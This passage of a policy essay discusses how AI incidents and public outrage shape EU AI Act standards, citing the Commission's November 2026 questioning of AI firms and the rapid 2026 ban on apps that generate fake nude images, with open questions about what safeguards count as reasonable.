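A frightening AI incident might equally lead to a finding that the standards are adequate, as the inquiry into the Equity Funding fraud concluded, or to a rushed change like the bank relief of 2008, which the IASB wrote in days and had to correct twice. The incident could also involve something the draft standards don't cover, since they deal with high-risk systems and much of the current worry concerns general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned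 OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The same month, the Commission's AI Office presented a review of incidents and technical progress to the Act's advisory forum. Those steps could lead to changes in the code of practice but would do little to speed up a standard on datasets.

The AI Act has already had one change of this kind. After apps that turn photographs of real people into fake nude images spread widely, legislators added a ban on such systems to the 2026 amendments. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had not included it. The ban became law in less than eight months and has applied since 2 December 2026. According to the regulation's opening paragraphs, the ban covers systems intended for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

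The legislators could move fast because the harm was obvious and hardly anyone would defend it in public. But they had to leave open which safeguards count as reasonable, a difficult technical question that developers need answered. The regulation gives examples, such as filtering prompts and training models to refuse, but no harmonised standard covers them. In this case public anger quickly produced a new rule, and companies will want a standard for complying with it.
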